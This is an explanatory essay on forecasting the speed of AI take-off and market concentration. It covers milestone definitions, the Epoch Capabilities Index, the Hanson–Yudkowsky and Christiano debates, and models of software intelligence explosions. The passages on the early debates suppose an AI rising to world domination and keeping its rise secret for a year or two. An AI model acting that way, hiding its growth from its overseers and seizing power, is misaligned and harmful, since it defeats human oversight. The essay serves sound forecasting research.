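# Forecasting and testing take-off speed and market concentration in advanced AI

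## What do forecasts of take-off speed and market concentration predict?

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how it would go. Some expect it to last months, because AI systems would by then be doing the research that improves AI. Others expect it to last many years, because experiments need chips and time however capable the researcher is. Forecasters also disagree about market concentration, meaning whether one developer or several would hold the most capable systems during take-off. A short take-off would leave governments and safety researchers little time to react, and a single leading developer could gain power that nobody could check.

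Take-off speed is the time between two stated milestones, whatever year it starts. People often confuse questions about take-off speed and market concentration with the question of when human-level AI will arrive. Take-off would be late and fast if human-level AI arrived in 2045 and vastly superhuman AI eight months later, and early and slow if they arrived in 2028 and 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model from the nonprofit group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the date and the length separately. In its simulations, an early arrival tends to go with a fast take-off because some of the same assumptions affect both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was unsure of that link. He thought a late arrival might bring an extremely fast take-off because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

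### Where take-off starts and ends

AI abilities do not all reach human level at the same time. A system can write excellent code and still have poor judgement about which experiments are worth running. The forecast date for "human-level AI" therefore depends heavily on what the forecaster means by it. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. Machines that were better at every task could presumably do every occupation, so much of that 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

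The group has largely given up the term "artificial general intelligence" for this reason and forecasts narrower milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set a higher bar for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a higher bar still, an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's milestone for the far end of take-off is superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, again at virtually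 all cognitive tasks.

AC and SAR could arrive far apart in time. With an AC, a company could turn any idea for an experiment into working code almost at once, but it would still have a limited number of chips to run experiments on. It would also still need what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, which a SAR has in addition to coding ability.

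Both definitions describe a choice that a company would make, so they avoid the question of whether a machine really understands anything. But no company will probably face the choice in such a pure form. People will have to infer whether an AC exists from productivity data and staff surveys, and they will disagree about the answer.

Even so, named milestones make take-off speed measurable, though the result depends heavily on which milestone a forecaster counts from. In a hypothetical history, an AC appears in January 2028, a SAR in January 2029, TED-AI in July 2029 and superintelligence in January 2030. Take-off then lasts two years counted from the AC, one year from the SAR and six months from TED-AI. In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

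Forecasts are also usually conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown when they give dates for SAR, so if governments paused AI development, a late SAR would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Fast or slow, one leader or several

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats speed and concentration as separate variables. The first is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and the second is whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI.

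| | One dominant developer | Several developers close together |
|---|---|---|
| Fast take-off | One company automates its own research first. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and a lead of a few months becomes too large to close. | Several companies with similar computing power automate their research within months of one another, and all of them climb quickly. |
| Slow take-off | Capabilities creep up over many years. The cost of chips drives rivals out, until one firm supplies nearly everyone. | Progress runs into limits of data and money. Ideas spread, cheap models stay close behind the best ones, and nobody gets far ahead. |

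*AI 2027* belongs in the top left. Nearly everything happens at the fictional company OpenBrain, although a Chinese rival that has stolen OpenBrain's model stays only a few months behind. The Centre for Future Generations' scenario "Take-off" belongs in the top right. In it, an American and a Chinese company have both nearly automated their research by the summer of 2028 and respond to each other's releases within days or months. The Centre's "Plateau" scenario fits the bottom right. The bottom left is the least developed of the four. In the scenario "Big AI", a few firms come to dominate the market, but that process would have to continue until only one firm remained for the scenario to fit here.

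Stories like these are evidence that the outcomes are coherent, not that any of them is likely. The change in the *AI 2027* team's views is more informative. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained why the scenario has a single leading company. When the team began work in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they built the scenario on that assumption. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but they kept the single leader because changing it would have required revisions throughout the story. They now think a close race is more likely, and Lifland added that they could probably have predicted this, since computing power was not going to be very concentrated.

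At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo still expected much the same sequence of events as in the scenario, perhaps a year or two slower, but he no longer expected any company to be as far ahead as OpenBrain. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that take-off would not be fast because rivals were closely matched. Anyone who argues this has to explain why fast take-off and closely matched rivals, the combination in the top right of the table, could not occur together.

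Speed and concentration can still influence each other. Lifland told AXRP that a close race might make companies hurry more, because they do not trust one another. It might also shorten how long a company keeps its best system to itself, and it would leave more centres of power that could check each other.

### What it is that can be concentrated

"The leader" may mean the developer with the best model, the most customers, the most chips or the most power over the others, and these may be different companies.

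Market concentration most obviously means concentration of capability, which is also the hardest kind to observe because developers do not release everything they have. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain's internal systems are often at least a few months ahead of anything the public can see. A ranking of released models could therefore show companies close together while one company had a much stronger unreleased model.

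Revenue and usage follow capability only loosely. Customers stay with a product that already works with their files and their employer's contracts, even when a rival's model is slightly better. In "Plateau", free models are good enough for many purposes, and the large companies react to stalled progress by selling office software designed to lock users in.

Computing power tends to come before capability, since it determines how large a model a developer can train and how many experiments it can run. Lifland attributes OpenAI's early lead mostly to a head start in using far more computing power than other companies. But a firm that owns many chips can rent them to a competitor, or use them to serve customers instead of for research.

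A company's ability to act against rivals depends partly on the state. Lifland said that if the government had a favourite among companies with nearly equal models, that company could "probably just crush their competitors". Writers on AI call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. A favoured company might gain this advantage without having the best model, and having the best model might not be enough if the company's government or chip supplier could stop it.

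For anything that divides into shares, economists have a standard measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With four firms holding 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms 2,500 and ten equal firms 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when the biggest firm takes customers from the smallest, even if the number of firms stays the same. The index doesn't track which firm holds which share, so it would stay the same if the top two firms swapped market shares every month.

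An industry can have different HHIs for revenue, users and chips at the same time. The HHI cannot measure capability, which needs another kind of scale because it does not divide into shares of a total.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers compare AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best models max out benchmarks within one to three years, so an old model and a new one may have no useful test in common. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks to put models on a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Suppose models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one. B's two results indicate how much harder the second test is, which allows a comparison between A and C.

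The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. A statistical procedure estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks at once, using only the scores and not release dates or computing power. A model needs at least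 four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It scores every other model relative to those two, with a 90% interval around each score. The scale has no maximum and no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. Test results give a better sense of how much models with different scores differ. The original GPT-4, at about 126, got 92% on a set of school-level maths problems and 1% on a mock olympiad-qualifying exam. GPT-5 got 87% on that exam and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

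Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, concede that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. The index predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software engineering and several did worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. This is a weakness for take-off forecasts, because two developers with equal scores could differ greatly in coding, the skill that matters most for an AC. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far they trail the leaders.

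### Lag and capability gap

A common scale allows two measures of how far behind a developer is. The capability gap is the difference in ability between two developers at the same moment. The lag is the time a developer takes to match a level the leader has already reached.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later estimated R1's capability at 139.7, against 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model then available. The capability gap was therefore three points, and the lag was about five weeks, because the first model to pass 139.7 was o1, released on 17 December 2024.

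Analysts often estimate the lag by dividing the gap in scores by the pace of progress. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, a three-point gap equals two and a half months, more than double the lag calculated from release dates. This calculation relies on smooth progress, but o1 scored six points above the previous best model. The scores are also uncertain, with intervals around leading models in 2026 mostly extending two or three points either side, equivalent to about seven to eleven weeks of progress. Using an earlier version of the ECI method with different units, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier moved 0.55 units a year. They concluded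 that several leading developers were probably a few months apart.

The lag that a gap represents depends on the rate of progress. A seven-point gap is a six-month lag at 14 points a year, but a fourteen-month lag at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without the reasoning step.

The conversion between months and index points would matter much more in a fast take-off. At 14 points a year, a follower that stays three months behind the leader trails by 3.5 points. If AI-driven research quadrupled the pace, the same three-month lag would equal 14 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a human. If that relation still held, a 14-point gap would mean the leader could complete tasks about seven times as long as the follower could.

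## Why did early writers disagree about a sudden jump and a single winner?

Most forecasts of a fast take-off trace back to a short argument by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

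Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. An explosion requires gains that stay large from one generation to the next. Good also started from a machine that already surpassed every human, which leaves open what the years before it would look like and whether one group or many would own such machines. Later writers disagreed about both questions.

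### A brain in a basement or an economy of AIs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog in late 2008 about whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside a single project. Yudkowsky's institute later published their posts and a transcript of their live 2011 debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their slang for an AI's sudden rise through self-improvement.

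Yudkowsky pictured a small team, much like the ones trying to build general AI at the time. It would add a few deep insights of its own to published research and produce an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed.

Yudkowsky argued that the processes behind past improvement had themselves stayed almost fixed. Evolution improved animals, which hardly ever improved evolution in return, and people improved technology with much the same brains as the first farmers. He thought an AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would end that pattern. In *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008), he compared the change to reinvesting the income from a bond. Without reinvestment, earnings grow linearly, y = mt, but with it they compound, following dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt). He expected self-improvement either to fizzle out, because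 improvements failed to lead to further ones, or to accelerate rapidly. A pace that people could comfortably follow would, in his view, require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

A commenter on the post objected that m can take any value, so the equation contains no dividing line between fast and slow. The objection is fair: money compounds at 3% a year too. Yudkowsky himself doubted that any mathematics could predict the path in numbers, and his case for a jump rests more on three other observations:

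- Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. A few last changes to the design of a mind might therefore matter enormously.
- Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years. A successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.
- Computer chips performed about two billion steps a second in 2008, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. Once somebody found the right software, high-grade thinking could suddenly run at computer speed.

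Writers on AI call each of the last two an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a new discovery suddenly makes useful. Yudkowsky expected the fastest improvement to start when an AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

Yudkowsky had a separate argument for a single winner, which was that AIs would find it hard to share their improvements. If two AIs with different designs both learn what an apple is, they store that knowledge in different forms, so neither can simply copy the other's concept. An improvement to one program's code is also useless to a program built another way. Each AI's gains would therefore stay within that AI and compound.

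Hanson expected change to be fast. He thought that farming and industry had each raised the world economy's growth rate about a hundredfold, and that a similar shift could come within a century. It would take several years and leave the economy growing 100 to 1,000 times faster. He doubted only that one project could capture this growth, though he gave that outcome a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it.

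Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The project seemed a good test of whether a head start in self-improving technology could beat the rest of the world. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the case differed from AI because Engelbart's tools only weakly improved the ability to make more tools.

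Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when a few design choices matter most, when early wins help secure later ones, and when competitors start with unequal resources. They shrink when information leaks, when firms share technical standards, and when they need one another's products. By his account, early life wiped out every rival form, but leads have shrunk since then. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours copying them. Northern Europe gained a good deal from starting the Industrial Revolution, but other regions traded with it and copied it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own growth.

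Hanson eventually came to think the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether growth would happen inside one system. He argued that new technologies often start out incompatible and converge on shared standards once they have paying customers. He expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content, the many small pieces of knowledge inside a system, which developers could share. He thought a lone project could race ahead only if architecture, the basic design, mattered far more than content and a few people could improve it very quickly. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which Hanson thought was far too little to overtake the whole world.

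The length of take-off mattered less to Hanson and Yudkowsky than one might expect. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting that an AI would rise to world domination within weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a two-year rise would support his argument just as well. Hanson replied that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult "but hardly unheard-of".

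### Bostrom's equation and the decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a common vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), with a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort rises tenfold while recalcitrance stays the same, progress is ten times as fast, but if recalcitrance also rises tenfold, progress doesn't speed up.

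At first the effort to improve the system comes from its developers and the rest of the world. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point when the system itself starts to contribute most of that effort. After that, every gain in intelligence also adds effort, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as steeply. Bostrom thought it might not, because one missing idea might have been holding everything back, there might be plenty of spare hardware, and a system that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries. He thought a slow take-off was unlikely. But the equation would describe Hanson's world equally well, with most of the effort coming from outside any single project, so the conclusion depends on the values a writer puts into it.

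Bostrom argues that whether a single project wins depends on how long take-off lasts compared with the leader's head start. Suppose the second-best project is six months behind. If take-off lasts a week, the leader finishes long before the follower begins, and may by then have a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts thirty years, several projects go through it side by side. A take-off of a year or two could end either way. The argument assumes that the follower cannot steal or copy the leader's methods during take-off, and that a more intelligent system can quickly turn its intelligence into power over others.

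AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, quotes the book's definitions, in which a fast take-off takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On this scale, Yudkowsky's two-year rise and Hanson's several-year transition are both moderate.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side of the debate with a 2018 essay. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that an AI slightly short of transformative would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected an AI that could make the world economy grow by perhaps 50% in a year to come before one that could make it grow by 100%. He expected the gap between the two to be years, not months or decades. He thought the dispute was mainly about what the world would look like before very powerful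 AI arrived.

Christiano thought the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was the best argument for a sudden jump, though still a weak one. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, so their failure to do any shows little about how hard the step to humans was. But developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so they wouldn't leave an AI useless when a small change would make it far more capable. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception to the rule that inferior versions of a technology come first.

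Yudkowsky liked to compare AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and the comparison helps show where he and Christiano disagree. Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI leads to. If k is above 1, the process grows without any help from people. If k is below 1, the process dies out, but each improvement that people make still produces 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k rises gradually over several years, AI research becomes many times more productive while it still depends on people, and everyone can see it happening. If a new insight or a sudden supply of chips raises k from 0.2 to 1.1 at once, there is almost no warning. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect the gradual rise, while Yudkowsky's overhangs are reasons to expect the jump.

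To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world produces. Take-off is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Suppose output grows by 3%, 10%, 25% and 45% in four successive years, and then by 100% in the fifth. Output has slightly more than doubled over the first four years, so take-off is slow. If growth in the first four years is instead 3%, 5%, 10% and 15%, output rises by only 37% before doubling in the fifth, so take-off is fast.

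Even a slow take-off would bring much faster economic growth than today's. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later exchanges, world output now takes about 25 years to double. That is growth of under 3% a year, whereas doubling in four years requires about 19%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's arguments, describes the take-off he expects as much faster than any mainstream view predicts. Another essay, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares this kind of gradual progress to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but skiing down would still be dangerous.

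"Slow" means that growth speeds up in stages, as it nearly always has. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled within some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but AI Impacts found no such doubling during the Industrial Revolution, so a fast take-off would break a pattern that has lasted about five thousand years.

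The test has drawbacks. Output can lag behind capability because laws, factories and customers' habits change slowly, and an AI could seize power before it affected economic statistics. The test also doesn't measure concentration, since the growth could come from one company or fifty.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated these questions in late 2021, partly in blog posts and finally in an online chat that lasted a few hours. Yudkowsky pointed to start-ups that succeed where large companies have failed. Christiano replied that start-ups seldom make sudden, unpredictable progress towards a particular technical goal, and that those that do account for little of overall technological progress. Their views partly overlapped. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast take-off by his own test, and 10–20% to a world as extreme as the one Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was confident of a runaway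 only for an AI well above the level of the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann, and less sure the further an AI was below that. They also made a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they could check sooner.

### Before and after human-level AI

| | Before roughly human-level AI | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No clear prediction. People still design the machines. | Machines design better machines, and people fall far behind. |
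| Yudkowsky | Little warning is necessary. AI projects keep their improvements to themselves, and there is no thriving trade in skills among specialised AIs. | A steep rise, perhaps over weeks and perhaps over two years, inside one system. The runaway may begin somewhat below human level. |
| Hanson | Many developers share standards and content, and leads stay modest. Computer emulations of human brains may well come first. | The world economy doubles in weeks or months, and many firms and their suppliers share the gains. |
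| Bostrom | People supply most of the effort. Progress may look ordinary until a missing piece falls into place. | The system supplies most of the effort. One project dominates if its lead is long compared with take-off. |
| Christiano | Slightly weaker AI has already transformed the economy, and output has doubled within four years. | Output doubles within one year. Superhuman AI arrives in a world that is already changing very fast. |

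All five expect rapid change at the end, so seeing it would not show which of them was right. The left-hand column distinguishes Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's much better. Ordinary economic growth counts against Christiano only if very powerful AI then arrives before growth has had time to accelerate. If the first one-year doubling came in 2030, a four-year doubling would have to be complete by the end of 2029 for Christiano to be right.

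Yudkowsky's position is harder to test early because much of it concerns what happens past a threshold that he cannot locate exactly. But in 2008 he named some outcomes that should not happen if he was right. One was a self-modifying AI improving itself to the level of a very smart human and then stopping. Another was programmers pushing an AI smoothly through that level to a mildly superhuman one without setting off an intelligence explosion. He wrote that steady progress up to the level of an average human was possible but would count against him "to some degree".

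### What large models changed

Building a leading model now takes enormous numbers of chips, and the companies that can pay for them are easy to identify and depend on suppliers. A small, unknown team is therefore a much less likely winner than it seemed in 2008. On Hanson's list, dependence on suppliers shrinks leads, but unequal resources widen them, and few organisations can afford to compete, so high costs don't settle whether there will be a single winner.

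Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how developers would build advanced AI. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer piece by piece, and he called the idea that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence "pure fantasy". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, finds Yudkowsky obviously right about Cyc, since today's best systems don't need it. But Yudkowsky had said that his work would "emphatically not" use neural networks, the technology behind all the leading models. He later acknowledged that the technology had advanced faster than he had described to Hanson. These models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that an AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows.

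Sharing improvements between AI systems has also become easier than Yudkowsky expected. Models with different internal designs all read and write ordinary language, so a developer can train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation. This weakens his main reason for expecting improvements to stay within one project, although a company can still keep its best model and research methods private.

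A sudden, large gain in hardware is also less plausible. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered the possibility of an AI that already used huge amounts of the available hardware, and accepted that a hundred times more would not be enough to make it take off. The largest training runs come close to that description. New software could still make far better use of the chips that companies already own, so this kind of overhang has not disappeared.

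A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suspected that a working AI would consist of a fairly small program, already well optimised, and a vast network of learned numbers that nobody could simply edit. Today's large language models are built much like that. To build a better successor, an AI has to think of a change, run experiments and train a new model, roughly as human researchers do, so a shortage of chips would slow it down too.

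## How is a take-off speed calculated from assumptions about AI research?

Good's argument left out how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. A standard equation in the economics of innovation includes this, and most recent calculations of take-off speed start from it. Researchers usually apply it to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software here means everything except the chips, including code, data and training methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

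### The growth equation

Let S stand for the level of AI software. The simplest measure of S is efficiency: S doubles when a company can get the same results from half as much computing. If E is the amount of research effort, then

dS/dt = c × E^λ × S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which S rises, and c is a constant that sets the units. λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the percentage growth a fixed research team can achieve by about 30%.

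The feedback comes from the size of the research team. Suppose AI can do all the research. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S and dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β) = S^(β(r−1)), where r = λ/β

Here r is the returns to research effort, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If r is 1.2, doubling the cumulative effort yields 1.2 doublings of software, enough to run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative effort requires only twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the number of AI researchers less than doubles, so each doubling of effort takes longer than the last and progress slows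 down.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling of S takes six months. With r = 2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes 71% as long. The doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 months and so on, and their total never exceeds about 20 months, however many there are. With r = 1.2, the doublings shorten much more slowly and add up to about seven and a half years. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last.

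| Returns (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years | Never finish |
| 0.7 | 11% longer | 15 months | 8.3 years | Never finish |

To get a take-off speed from this, a forecaster also needs the number of doublings between the chosen milestones, which the equation doesn't provide. If superintelligence needed software about a thousand times better than a SAR's, that would be ten doublings, and the fourth column would give the length of take-off. The equation also describes one research effort with its own chips, so it can't forecast how many companies would go through take-off at the same time.

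An estimate of r is not enough to calculate a speed, because the speed also depends on β. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the doublings take a total of 12 months when β is 1 and about 38 months when β is 0.25.

Chan and colleagues work through an example using numbers from real research fields. They set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They also assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, software is improving ten times as fast as it does now, and gains that currently need twelve months need only five weeks or so.

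This calculation may underestimate take-off speed because it starts from today's pace, leaving out any jump when a huge AI workforce first joins a few thousand human researchers. But its λ of 1.40 may make take-off look too fast. That value means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, and most economists who use the equation cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the estimate rises from 17 months to about 23.

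### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Whenever r is above 1, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. In Chan and colleagues' example, S becomes infinite about two months after progress reaches ten times today's pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He compares the equation to exponential growth in biology, which describes a population well early on but fails once food or space runs short. The equation could still be useful if it fitted over a large range of capability before it broke down.

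One limit is the best possible software for a given set of chips. As developers approached it, r would fall below 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far away this limit is, partly by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. They describe the resulting figures as especially speculative. In a later online discussion, one author accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the paper's simulations.

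How much the limit affects take-off speed depends on r. Moving it from ten doublings to twenty would make the final system a thousand times better. This would add less than three weeks to take-off in the table's r = 2 case, but almost two years in the r = 1.2 case.

The time it takes to build each new system is likely to matter sooner. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that S cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs for leading models can now take three months or more. In the r = 2 case, the tenth doubling takes eight days, which is too short for such a run. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, doublings would stop getting faster after the third, and ten doublings would take 34 months instead of 20.

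A single training run might produce more than one doubling, though, so growth could keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time. Developers can also repeatedly improve an existing model with further training, which takes less time than starting again, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs. Nobody has good evidence on how much these workarounds can help.

Ord also points out that economists chose this form of equation partly for convenience. If the speed of progress were proportional to S × log(S), S would still eventually grow faster than any exponential, but it would stay finite at every date. A forecast of extremely fast progress therefore doesn't depend on S becoming infinite.

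### When chips hold research back

The calculation so far includes only labour as an input to research. AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and by definition the number of chips does not grow during a software intelligence explosion. Research hits a compute bottleneck if a shortage of chips limits its speed however much labour is available.

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a constant-elasticity production function:

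research output = (w × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

C is the compute available for experiments, L is labour and w is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to C^w × L^(1−w), so with equal weights, ten times the labour gives √10, or about 3.2, times the output.

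The table gives the increase in research output when labour grows and compute stays the same, with equal weights on both.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 2,550 times | No limit |

A 10,000-fold increase in the number of researchers is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate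 assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have done much of the work on software intelligence explosions. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a σ of 0.83 means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At 30 times today's pace, a year of progress would take 12 days, so a bottleneck of this strength would rule out an endless explosion but still allow a very fast take-off. With σ at 0.5, progress would only double in speed.

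The value of r that an explosion requires also depends on the elasticity, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, because only half of the growth in labour carries through to research. If σ is below 1, output hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

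### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated how strongly compute per employee responded to the relative price. The more companies increase compute per employee as chips get cheaper, the easier it is to substitute compute for researchers, and the higher σ is.

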